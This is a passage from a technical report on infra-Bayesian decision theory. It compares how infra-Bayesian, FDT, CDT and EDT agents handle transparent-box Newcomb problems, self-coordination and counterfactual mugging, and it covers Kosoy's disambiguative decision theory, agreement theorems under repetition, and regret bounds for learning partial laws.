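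A more accurate Omega makes this process slower. If *e* is 0.001, the one-boxer's worst case over 100 episodes is 0.904, compared with 0.998 for the two-boxer. It takes about 10,000 episodes to bring the one-boxer's worst case down to 0.037. One-boxing is strictly better from the second episode on, but the margin is small at first, so an agent with low but nonzero regret might still two-box.

Another way to break the tie is to make contradictions worse for Murphy. Suppose *e* is 0.1 and the losses are rescaled linearly to run from 0.9 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. A contradiction still counts as 0, so Murphy now gives up at least 0.9 whenever mass vanishes. Even in a single episode, the worst-case loss is then about 0.900 for the one-boxer and 0.990 for the two-boxer, so the agent one-boxes. An infinite reward for contradictions has the same effect for any positive *e*.

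Appel found a similar near-tie in Parfit's hitchhiker. In this problem, a driver rescues a traveller dying in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay after reaching the city. By the time payment is due, the traveller is already safe, just as an agent that sees a full box already knows the million is there.

In Appel's example, the driver does the opposite of what the traveller's policy calls for one time in a hundred. The loss is 1 for death, 0.6 for survival after paying and 0.5 for survival without paying. If the driver foresees the policy, a payer has an expected loss of 0.604 and a non-payer 0.995. If Murphy chooses the prediction, the payer's worst case rises to 0.99, because Murphy can predict a refusal and only 1 per cent of the probability mass then leads to a contradiction. The non-payer's worst case remains 0.995. The agent pays, but Appel thought the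 small difference showed that it wasn't reasoning properly, and that slight changes to the problem could make it choose wrongly.

### Pseudocausal and stable problems

Two conditions distinguish these versions. Let P_π be the distribution of outcomes if Omega correctly predicts policy π, and let C_π be the set of histories in which all the agent's actions agree with π. If P_π(C_π′) = 1, then π and π′ can differ only in situations that never arise under π.

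A problem is pseudocausal if, for any policies π and π′,

P_π(C_π′) = 1 implies P_π = P_π′.

In words, what happens never depends on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero.

A problem is stable if it has some FDT-optimal policy π* such that, for any policy π,

P_π(C_π*) = 1 implies that π is also FDT-optimal.

This means that an agent with a suboptimal policy must have some chance of reaching a situation in which π* would have acted differently.

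| Version | Pseudocausal | Stable | Infra-Bayesian choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-box | No | Yes | FDT-optimal |
| Full-box | No | No | Indifferent between an optimal and a suboptimal policy |
| Full-box with noise | Yes | Yes | FDT-optimal with two or more episodes |

In the empty-box version, the best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. An agent with this policy sees only full boxes. An agent that always two-boxes would act the same way in front of a full box, but Omega would leave its box empty, so the problem is not pseudocausal. The problem is stable because an agent that always two-boxes sees an empty box, where the best policy would one-box, and an agent that always one-boxes sees a full box, where the best policy would two-box.

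The full-box version fails both conditions. An agent that always two-boxes sees only empty boxes, and its actions match those of the FDT-optimal policy that two-boxes if the box is empty and one-boxes if it is full. The two policies differ only when the box is full, which never happens to this agent. Similarly, an agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty never sees a full box, and its actions match those of the other FDT-optimal policy, which always one-boxes.

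Noise makes the problem pseudocausal because a two-boxer now sees a full box some of the time. One-boxers still never see an empty box, but what they would do if they saw one does not affect Omega.

Writers on infra-Bayesianism use "pseudocausal" for both conditions. Gelb's "pseudocausality" is what this report calls stability, so the empty-box version is pseudocausal by Gelb's definition. In a 2025 note, Kosoy names the two conditions separately and introduces stability as the weaker one, but then states that every stable problem is pseudocausal and not the reverse, which would make stability the stronger condition.

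This seems to be a slip, because pseudocausality implies stability, not the reverse. Suppose a problem is pseudocausal, and let π* be any FDT-optimal policy. If P_π(C_π*) = 1, then π and π* lead to the same distribution of outcomes, so they have the same expected loss and π is also optimal. Every pseudocausal problem is therefore stable. The empty-box version, which Kosoy's own note lists as stable but not pseudocausal, shows that the converse is false.

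The opaque-box problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal, because the agent has some chance of facing the relevant decision under every policy. The general theorem in the next section requires only stability.

### Whether the failure matters

Kosoy is inclined to think that nobody should expect an agent to succeed in the full-box version with a perfect Omega, but calls the question debatable. When a learner observes something that a hypothesis rules out, it has to discard that hypothesis and rely on its others. But a theory that fixes the best policy in advance, such as UDT, can require an agent to act on a hypothesis even after an observation contradicts it, which Kosoy calls being "too updateless".

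The argument is about which problems fairly test a decision theory. Yudkowsky has used the example of a problem that rewards agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Failing it would not make an agent irrational, so any comparison of decision theories needs a criterion of fairness. Kosoy proposes that this criterion include pseudocausality, because infra-Bayesianism's guarantees about learning depend on a condition of this kind. The drawback is that an agent that could bind itself before Omega's prediction would want to become a one-boxer, so the infra-Bayesian agent may follow a policy that it would have wanted to change. Kosoy accepts this drawback for problems that are not pseudocausal.

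Kosoy also argues that a real agent is never certain what problem it faces, so it is natural to exclude situations of probability zero. Any fixed chance that Omega fills the box for a two-boxer turns the full-box version into the noisy one. But this defence is weaker when the chance is very small. If *e* is 0.001, the two policies remain close for hundreds of episodes, so an agent facing an almost perfect Omega may not have time to benefit from the noise.

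The critic who objected to the Nirvana trick in the opaque-box problem thinks its failure in the full-box version is more than an unusual exception. In the critic's view, the failure shows that the method only returns the assumptions the modeller put in, and does not solve the problem of counterfactuals, which is how to evaluate actions that an agent will not take. The critic expects a good learner to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy replied that there is probably an impossibility theorem that rules this out, but did not state or prove one.

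Such a theorem would have to cover more than the simple repeated game, because blind trial and error succeeds there. A learner could try each of the four policies for a few episodes and record the average loss. Omega would fill the box whenever the learner was following a policy that one-boxes in front of a full box, so the learner would soon find that these policies have a lower average loss. Kosoy thinks this approach misses the point, which is that an agent should be able to exploit regularities in the world.

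The empty-box version is also evidence against using pseudocausality as the test of fairness. Its best policy depends on what the agent would do in front of an empty box that it never sees, so Kosoy's criterion would exclude this version. Yet the infra-Bayesian agent finds that policy in a single episode. Stability fits the results better, and Kosoy had already allowed that a weaker criterion than pseudocausality might be enough.

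Another critic suggested that the theory considers the statistics of an environment and not its internal workings. An FDT agent considers which outcomes follow logically from its program's output, while an infra-Bayesian agent considers which actions look good across the distributions it thinks possible. The critic thought progress on transparent boxes would require a better treatment of uncertainty about logical facts. Kosoy disagreed with most of this, because infra-Bayesian hypotheses reflect the structure of the problem, but saw some truth in it, since an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn and cannot simply include a given system of logical relationships.

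Some philosophers reject the standard by which the agent fails. Wolfgang Schwarz, reviewing the case for FDT, argues that it is rational to take both transparent boxes because this guarantees an extra $1,000. He accepts that almost all one-boxers get a million dollars and most two-boxers get $1,000, but does not think this makes one-boxing rational. If he is right, missing out on the million does not count against the infra-Bayesian agent. But his view does not support infra-Bayesianism either, because the worst-case rule is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing when the agent sees a full box, and favours one-boxing when there is noise.

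### The verdict of infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory by Kosoy and Appel, gives a different answer. A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, including which programs the universe runs, and the agent locates itself by looking for its own program. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its program's outputs agree with that policy. If Omega makes its prediction by running the program on the input "full box", the agent's response to that input has consequences even if the agent never sees a full box. Kosoy concluded that a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated form of the full-box version. It would still disagree with UDT in some other problems, because it takes responsibility for a run of its program only if the universe also ran the program at each earlier step and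 the program chose the actions in its memory. Without this restriction, the agent could not trust its memories enough to learn from them. Suppose the agent presses button A or B before facing Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent that presses A may regard the version of itself that pressed B as a different agent whose behaviour it does not control, and so take both boxes.

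## When the infra-Bayesian choice matches FDT's

The infra-Bayesian rule recommends an FDT-optimal policy in five of the six Newcomb-like problems covered so far, although in one of the five it does so only if the problem is repeated. CDT and EDT each recommend an FDT-optimal policy in only one of the six.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Infra-Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
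| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | Two-box | No answer | One-box if empty, two-box if full | Same as FDT |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version | Two-box | No answer | One-box if full | Indifferent if full |
| Full-box version with noise | Two-box | Two-box | One-box if full | One-box if full, with two or more rounds |

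In all six problems a predictor responds to the agent's policy, so each policy has its own distribution of outcomes. An FDT agent knows which distribution belongs to which policy. An infra-Bayesian agent has the same distributions but must work out which ones could apply to it by comparing the actions they contain with the actions it would take. This comparison fails in the full-box version because nothing in a two-boxer's outcome contradicts a plan to one-box when the box is full.

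### Disambiguative decision theory

Kosoy turned this comparison into a general theory and presented it at a 2025 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. It starts with a set of outcomes, a set of policies, a loss function L with values between 0 and 1, and the sets C_π from the previous section, which contain the outcomes consistent with each policy π. An FDT problem adds the distributions P_π, each of which gives probability only to outcomes in C_π. The FDT rule is to choose the policy that achieves

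min over π of E_{P_π}[L].

In disambiguative decision theory (DDT), Kosoy's name for the infra-Bayesian rule in this setting, the agent has a single supracontribution Θ over outcomes. Θ is ambiguous about the agent's own policy, because it covers what might happen under any of them. To evaluate π, the agent deletes every outcome outside C_π, leaves the remaining mass unscaled, and takes the worst case. Deleting those outcomes removes the ambiguity, which explains the name. The rule is to choose the policy that achieves

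min over π of [ max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(*x*) L(*x*) ],

where the sum covers the outcomes *x* in C_π.

To translate an FDT problem into this form, Kosoy takes the smallest supracontribution that contains every P_π. Mixing distributions or removing mass never raises the worst-case loss, so Murphy can always do best by picking one of the original distributions. The worst-case loss of π is then

W(π) = max over *q* of Σ P_*q*(*x*) L(*x*),

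again summed over C_π, where *q* is the policy that Murphy predicts. The earlier tables of policies and predictions calculated this quantity. The translation requires no other information. To translate an FDT problem for an EDT agent, one must also specify what the agent believes about its own policy, and a CDT agent needs a causal interpretation as well.

The two rules agree in a single round if the problem is what Kosoy calls formally causal, meaning that P_π and P_*q* give the same probability to any outcome consistent with both policies. A policy then affects the probability of an outcome only through the actions in that outcome. A wrong prediction can only delete part of P_π, and Murphy gains nothing from it. The opaque-box problem is formally causal, even though the agent's choice does not physically cause the million to be in the box. XOR blackmail is not formally causal, because the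 outcome with termites and no letter contains no decision by the agent, yet has probability 0.01 if the agent would pay and zero if it would refuse.

EDT also agrees with FDT in formally causal problems, provided that EDT can be applied. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember at the second whether there was a first. Leaving at the first exit yields 0, leaving at the second yields 4, and never leaving yields 1. The same decision can arise twice on one journey, so EDT needs an extra rule for the probability the driver should assign to being at the first exit. FDT and DDT don't need this rule because they compare whole policies. If the driver can toss a coin at each exit, leaving on heads yields 1.25 on average, more than always driving on or always leaving.

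Most of the problems in the table are not formally causal, and for these Kosoy's main theorem relies on repetition. In the repeated problem, the agent may change its policy between rounds in response to earlier outcomes, Murphy makes a new prediction each round, and the loss is the average over all rounds. According to the theorem, every stable problem has a number N such that DDT and FDT agree whenever the problem repeats at least N times. Stability, defined in the previous section, requires that an agent with a suboptimal policy has some chance of reaching a situation where a particular optimal policy would act differently. The smaller that chance, the more rounds are needed. Kosoy states the theorem without proof and believes it still holds if the agent sees only part of each round's outcome.

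### Why repetition works

Gelb proved a version for an agent with no fixed end date, whose discount γ approaches 1. Let V be the lowest expected loss any policy has by FDT's standard. If the problem is stable, the lowest worst-case loss under the corresponding supra-POMDP approaches V. If a family of policies has regret under the supra-POMDP that goes to zero, its FDT loss also approaches V.

One half of the proof is that no policy has a worst-case loss below V. This holds because Murphy can always predict correctly, so a policy's worst-case loss is never below its FDT loss.

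For the other half, suppose the agent follows π₀, the optimal policy from the definition of stability, in every round. To make it lose more than V in some round, Murphy must predict a different policy *q*. If π₀ agreed with every outcome that *q* could produce, *q* would also be optimal by stability, and the loss would be only V. Every harmful prediction therefore risks a contradiction. Murphy has only finitely many policies to predict in a single round, so for some α < 1, every harmful prediction leaves at most a fraction α of the mass.

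If Murphy makes *m* harmful predictions, at most α^*m* of the mass survives, so the agent's expected loss is at most α^*m*. The loss is also at most V + (1 − γ^*m*), because *m* rounds have a combined weight of at most 1 − γ^*m*, even if they come first. The first bound is small when *m* is large, and the second is close to V when *m* is small. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.9999, for example, 44 or more harmful predictions leave less than 1 per cent of the mass, while fewer than 44 add less than 0.0044 to the loss. The worst-case loss is then less than 0.01 above V, and the difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

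The result about regret follows because a policy's FDT loss lies between V and its worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss is close to V, the FDT loss must be too.

### Coordinating with oneself

In several of Kosoy's examples, the agent's payoff in one situation depends on what it would choose in another. In the self-coordination problem, Omega tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise.

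The FDT-optimal policies are to press A on both heads and tails, or B on both. A CDT agent may press C instead. If it thinks it would have been equally likely to press each button had the coin landed the other way, it expects only $1.33 from pressing A. An EDT agent with the same beliefs makes the same choice. Pressing C is also self-confirming, because an agent that expects to press C on the other side would get nothing by pressing A on this one.

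The table gives the infra-Bayesian calculation for one round. The loss is the shortfall from $4, divided by 4.

| Agent's policy | Loss if Murphy predicts correctly | Loss under the worst wrong prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on both sides | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C on both sides | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.25 |

If an agent always presses A, Murphy can predict A on heads and B on tails. On heads, the agent presses A and gets nothing, because the prediction for tails is B. On tails, it contradicts the prediction and half the mass vanishes. In a single round, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore presses C, which doesn't match FDT's choice.

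Repetition corrects this quickly. Murphy loses half of the mass with each wrong prediction, so over *n* rounds the worst-case average loss from always pressing A is 0.5/*n*, while the worst case from always pressing C stays at 0.25. The two policies tie over two rounds, and always pressing A is better from three rounds on.

The agreement is not quite exact with these losses. An agent could press A until the last round and then press C if it has received $4 every time. Its worst-case average is also 0.5/*n*, because Murphy does just as much damage by making a wrong prediction earlier. The rule therefore permits this policy, even though the policy earns a dollar less than always pressing A. Ties like this can arise when the FDT-optimal loss is exactly zero, so Kosoy's theorem has to be read slightly more loosely there. They don't affect Gelb's version, because the loss from one bad round becomes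 negligible as the number of rounds grows.

The prisoner's dilemma can take the same form. Omega tosses a coin and shows it to the agent, which then cooperates or defects. The other player is the same agent in the case where the coin landed the other way, and Omega predicts what it would have chosen there. With the losses used earlier for the repeated game, each player loses 0.3 if both cooperate and 0.7 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector loses nothing.

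| Agent's policy | Loss if Murphy predicts correctly | Loss under the worst wrong prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on both sides | 0.3 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate on one side only | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Defect on both sides | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

FDT recommends cooperating on both sides. In a single round, the infra-Bayesian rule ranks this equally with cooperating on only one side. Over two rounds, always cooperating has a worst-case average loss of 0.325, while every plan that is suboptimal by FDT's standard has at least 0.35. From three rounds on, always cooperating has a worst-case average loss of 0.3, the same as its FDT loss.

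A CDT agent defects, because defecting lowers its loss by 0.3 regardless of what it would have done on the other side. Kosoy says an EDT agent defects too, whatever it believes about its own policy. This seems to hold only if the agent treats its two choices as independent. An EDT agent that is 90 per cent sure it would make the same choice on both sides would expect a loss of 0.37 from cooperating and 0.63 from defecting, so it would cooperate.

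### Adding a constant to every loss

Adding the same number to every loss can change the best choice under DDT, but never does under CDT, EDT or FDT. If every loss in the self-coordination problem rises by 1, always pressing A has a worst case of 1, because Murphy now gets 0.5 × 2 = 1 from a wrong prediction and 1 from a correct one. Always pressing C has a worst case of 1.25. The agent now presses A even in a single round, although the change should not matter to it. Dividing the new losses by 2 to bring them back between 0 and 1 doesn't change the choice.

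As in the noisy full-box version, the constant matters because higher losses make a contradiction worse for Murphy. Kosoy suspects that this dependence is an unavoidable result of learning, where the bounds on the loss function are important, but has not worked out the argument.

Kosoy has also studied what happens as the constant grows without limit. Murphy then never risks a contradiction, so for problems translated from FDT, the worst case of π covers only the predictions *q* for which P_*q*(C_π) = 1. Kosoy calls the resulting theory idealised disambiguative decision theory. Its recommendations do not depend on constants, and in a stable problem every policy it recommends is FDT-optimal, even if the problem is not repeated.

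It looks like a better theory, but Kosoy thinks it is incompatible with learning because it responds abruptly to tiny changes in probability. In the noisy full-box version, Omega fills the box for a two-boxer with probability *e*. If *e* is zero, the idealised worst case for an agent that would one-box in front of a full box is a loss of 0.999. If *e* is positive, however small, a prediction of two-boxing risks a contradiction, and the worst case drops to about 0.001. A learner cannot determine from any finite amount of experience that *e* is exactly zero rather than extremely small. Ordinary DDT avoids this jump because its worst-case loss changes gradually with *e*, but it needs more rounds when *e* is small.

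All these results assume a deterministic policy, but a predictor might respond to the probabilities with which an agent acts. Kosoy has sketched a rule for such cases within infra-Bayesian physicalism, the later theory in which the agent looks for its own program in the universe. The rule scores a randomised policy by comparing it with all other policies, adding each one's worst-case loss to its distance from the agent's actual policy and taking the lowest total. Kosoy conjectures that the agent's behaviour becomes FDT-optimal after enough repetitions if the predictor's response is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the agent's probabilities changes the response by at most a proportional amount. Bell and colleagues' predictor, which fills the box as often as the agent one-boxes, would meet this condition, but an Omega that fills the box only for agents certain to one-box would not.

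### Whether FDT is the right standard

These theorems take the distributions P_π as given. The rules of a story about Omega supply them, but in general an FDT agent has to work out what the world would be like if its decision function had a different output, and nobody has explained how to do this for every case. If a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) accept that FDT agents must therefore reason about impossible worlds. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* describes this as a big challenge for FDT as it stands.

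In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why the gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents reasoned this way, a false supposition about their decision function would imply that box B was empty, that it was full, and that it contained a round square. It is also unclear what else should change under the supposition, such as the function's outputs in other problems, and this could affect what the agent should do. Schwarz asks why the agent does not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is at least possible.

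Gelb's and Kosoy's definitions come close to this suggestion, because they index outcomes by the agent's policy rather than by the output of a mathematical function. But they don't specify where the distributions come from when no story provides them, and Kosoy considers FDT ill-defined in this deeper sense. DDT only requires the agent to have a supracontribution over outcomes, which it can learn.

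Other writers have tried to repair FDT directly. *Operationalizing FDT* adds logical facts to a causal graph and defines a "logical do-operator", modelled on the operation CDT uses to represent an intervention. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* does without a general account of logical counterfactuals. Its agent starts with the CDT choice and looks for processes in the world that match its own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabelled. It departs from CDT only if acting on such a match has higher expected utility after allowing for the chance that the match is not real. The agent one-boxes if Omega predicts its choice by simulating it, but two-boxes if Omega checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, because it has no reason to think its decision controls the gene.

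Even a precise version of FDT would not satisfy critics who reject its verdicts. In Schwarz's main example, someone can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. If the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting who will pay, FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed and won't face the situation again. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

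FDT's defenders reply that its followers end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents are compared. On average, purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents, partly because they face fewer threats. But if an FDT agent and a CDT agent are in the same situation, with the threat already made or the transparent box already full, the CDT agent does better. Schwarz prefers the second comparison but admits he cannot show that it is the right one. He adds that a designer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail or cooperate with its twin could give a CDT agent pride or concern for others.

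A further example, which Schwarz calls Procreation, is meant to show FDT agents doing worse even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position would not have children and would have a better life.

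Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that the meaning of "depends" already favours one theory or another. A CDT theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends on what is in the box, which the agent does not control. Kosoy's conditions of pseudocausality and stability are more exact, but they do not settle this dispute, because they refer to the distributions P_π and so already assume FDT's view of what depends on what. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives the counterexample of a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. This objection is weaker, because the government punishes people for holding a theory and not for any choice the theory recommends.

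The disagreement is narrower than it may seem. *Pragmatic FDT* says, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". In counterfactual mugging, a critic can object that the payer loses $100 for nothing in the heads branch. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses a problem with no such branch. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paed had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays on both sides ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that refuses on both gets nothing. A strict critic could still say that once the coin has landed, Omega's prediction about the other side is fixed, so handing over $100 only makes the agent poorer. Someone who accepts that argument has no reason to count agreement with FDT in infra-Bayesianism's favor.

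### Stability under precommitment

Kosoy responds to these doubts by replacing FDT with a different test. A theory is stable under precommitment in a given problem if an agent that follows it gains nothing by committing in advance. Formally, Kosoy adds options that let the agent commit to a policy before the problem begins, after which it makes no more decisions. The theory passes if at least one of its optimal policies uses none of these options.

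This test measures each theory against its own standard of what is best, so it does not require logical counterfactuals. EDT fails it in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent's only optimal policy is to commit to refusing before any letter comes. CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that could act before Omega's prediction would commit to one-boxing.

According to Kosoy, EDT is stable in formally causal problems of this kind. CDT is stable if the commitment affects only the agent's own later decisions, so that nobody else reacts to it. When Kosoy translates either sort of problem for an infra-Bayesian agent, DDT is also stable, even in a single round. The idealised version of DDT is stable in the larger class of pseudocausal problems. Kosoy expects a similar result for ordinary DDT when those problems repeat, but has not stated it formally. Kosoy found the original definition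 for CDT unsatisfactory and replaced it with one based on causal graphs.

The new standard gives infra-Bayesianism an advantage over CDT and EDT that does not depend on FDT being right, but it will not persuade every critic. Schwarz notes that decision theorists have long accepted that an agent can benefit from being irrational. On that view, a CDT agent may sensibly bind itself to one-box and, if it missed the chance, sensibly take both boxes. Its wish to commit shows that commitment is useful, but leaves open what an agent that has not bound itself should do. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the matter as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory, and argues that this leads to the same recommendations while seeming less absurd. An agent designer may not need to resolve the question, because they would want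 the system to follow the policy that looks best beforehand, and a system that tries to bind itself has departed from that policy.

### Problems that happen only once

One reader asked Kosoy why the theory concentrates on repeated problems. Much of FDT's appeal came from its advice in problems that happen only once, where it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a similar agent in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is less surprising in repeated games, because tit-for-tat can sustain it.

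The infra-Bayesian rule matches FDT from the first round on four of the six problems in the table. But even these results assume that the agent already has a suitable law, and an agent that had never encountered a predictor would have little reason to give that law much weight.

Kosoy mainly replied that agents have to learn their models, and that repeating a problem is the simplest way to let them gather evidence. Kosoy also suspects that repetition improves people's intuitions. Two-boxing is harder to defend if the experiment happens every day and the agent leaves with far more money each time it takes one box. The existence of tit-for-tat does not explain how learners would come to cooperate, because of the grain-of-truth problem.

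A more ambitious reply draws on Abram Demski's idea that every game is a repeated game in "logical time". An agent can think through many versions of a problem before it acts, and it gains some experience from each one. Kosoy has proposed a design for "metacognitive" agents that would make this precise. One part of the agent learns by running computations as thought experiments, and the other part uses what the first has learned to deal with the physical world, where mistakes may be irreversible. The amount of computation plays the role of the number of rounds, so a result about repeated problems could apply to a problem that physically happens once.

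An agent that rehearses in this way would not always make the choice that is optimal under FDT. In a "logical" counterfactual mugging, the mugger replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. Kosoy expects the agent to refuse to pay if every rehearsal used the same digit, but to pay if each used a new one. Kosoy has left open exactly when such an agent's behaviour would converge to the FDT-optimal policy.

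## Whether an agent can learn these choices

To say that infra-Bayesian agents learn to deal with predictors is to make three claims at once:

- The best policy in the agent's model of the problem is FDT-optimal.
- Any learner whose regret on that model goes to zero ends up with the FDT-optimal loss.
- A practical algorithm can achieve such vanishing regret.

For stable problems that repeat often enough, the agreement theorems in the previous section prove the claims about the best policy and convergence. Nobody has proved the claim about a practical algorithm for the supra-POMDPs that describe Newcomb-like problems, although Kosoy, Appel and others have made progress with simpler laws.

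### Which laws an agent can learn

The convergence theorem applies only if the learner's regret vanishes on the supra-POMDP. A real agent does not know which problem it faces, so the whole class of laws it considers has to be learnable.

The simplest learnable laws are bandit laws. A bandit is an environment in which the probability of each observation depends only on the current action, called an arm. A bandit law gives each arm a credal set, and Murphy may pick a different distribution from the chosen arm's set in every round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every class of bandit laws is learnable if the number of arms is finite.

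The learner in the proof usually plays the arm with the lowest average loss so far. It tries the other arms less and less often but never stops trying them. Suppose some true law guarantees that arm A loses at most 0.6 a round on average. However Murphy behaves, the average loss from A will settle at or below 0.6. If the learner mostly plays another arm, that arm's average must be at least as low, because otherwise the learner would go back to A. Its overall average therefore ends up no higher than 0.6, and the same argument works for every true law in the class.

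Murphy knows the learner's policy and can try to deceive it. For example, arm B might lose only 0.1 a round for 1,000 rounds and then lose 1 in every round. The learner leaves B after about 1,250 bad rounds, when its average loss on B reaches 0.6 a round. Arm A guaranteed the same average loss, so Murphy gains nothing from the deception.

Kosoy proved a more general result for laws with hidden states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine a credal set for the next state. A class of such laws is learnable if each law has finitely many states and is "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever Murphy does, so there are no traps. The theorem applies to "crisp" laws, which use ordinary probability distributions. The supra-POMDPs for Newcomb-like problems also need contributions whose mass can vanish, so the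 theorem does not cover them as it stands.

Learnability also does not limit how much computation an agent needs. Finding the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss under a prior is usually intractable. Bayesian agents already face this problem, which is why learning theorists look for algorithms that have low regret without being exactly optimal.

### Scoring actions and scoring policies

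The bandit learner scores individual actions, so it can fail when a predictor responds to its policy, as in counterfactual mugging. Bell and colleagues proved that such learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if it is still a best response once the predictor has foreseen it.

The Death in Damascus problem shows that such a policy may have to be random. An agent must spend the day in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects to find the agent. Suppose the agent goes to Damascus with probability *p*, and Death predicts Damascus with the same probability. If being caught has a loss of 1, the expected loss is *p* in Damascus and 1 − *p* in Aleppo. Unless *p* is one half, one city is safer and the agent has a reason to change its policy.

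Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some problems a learner normally cannot converge to it. The learner cannot converge to any other policy either, so its behaviour never settles.

A learner that scores whole policies avoids this limit, even in the full-box version of Newcomb's problem, because it can treat each policy for an episode as an arm of an ordinary bandit. Kosoy has noted that Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose losses an opponent may control, would learn any finite set of hypotheses about problems that restart each episode. The learner only has to treat the best policy for each hypothesis as an arm.

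Proving that some learner exists is therefore easy, at least in this setting, but the learner may need a huge amount of experience. For any learner, there is a bandit with K arms and losses between 0 and 1 on which the learner's total regret over T rounds is at least about √(KT)/20. This follows from a standard lower bound that *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses as background. An agent with twenty yes-or-no choices has about a million policies. If it does not know how the policies are related, it may need 26 million episodes to bring its average regret down to 0.01.

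Often the policies are closely related. Suppose Omega shows the agent one of twenty colours before each Newcomb problem, and fills the opaque box according to what the agent would do after seeing that colour. There are still about a million policies, but the agent only has to learn which choice is better for each colour. An agent that knew this could try one-boxing and two-boxing once for each colour and then choose correctly every time. A good learner with supra-POMDPs as hypotheses could exploit this structure, which blind trial and error ignores.

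When Kosoy answered the critic of the Nirvana trick, infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was a standard for algorithms to meet, and nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for supra-POMDPs. Kosoy thought that one very probably existed, and cited results for simpler kinds of law as evidence. Part of the difficulty would remain without predictors, because finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even in an ordinary POMDP. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

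### Regret bounds for partial laws

Later papers have focused on how fast an agent can learn partial laws. They add up regret over a fixed number of rounds T, without discounting later rounds. If total regret grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per round is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies bandits that may have infinitely many arms. One example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Two roads run from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable, and may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the two unknown averages and leaves the split to Murphy.

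The usual bandit theories do not apply to this city. One assumes each setting of the lights has a fixed average result, which is false if drivers' preferences change from day to day. Another allows the results to change but assumes they depend on the settings in a regular way, which may be false because drivers might abruptly change their route when a red light becomes slightly longer.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit its experience so far. It picks the one with the lowest guaranteed loss and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the set. Then it picks again. Infra-Bayesian haggling uses the same combination of optimism about which hypothesis is true and pessimism about what Murphy will do. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term of the regret bound is

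R × D² × W^(5/6) × √T / S.

D is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, and W is the number of independent constraints it places on the average outcome. R depends on how the hypotheses are parametrised. S is small if the constraints only graze the edge of the range of possible outcomes. A small error about a constraint can then greatly change what Murphy can do. The number of arms does not appear, so the algorithm, unlike trial and error, can handle infinitely many arms.

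Learning can be much faster if there is a positive "gap". Suppose a false hypothesis predicts at least as good a result as the true one but leads the agent to choose a worse arm. The gap is the smallest possible distance between the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm. If it is above zero, playing the arm soon shows that the hypothesis is false, and total regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T.

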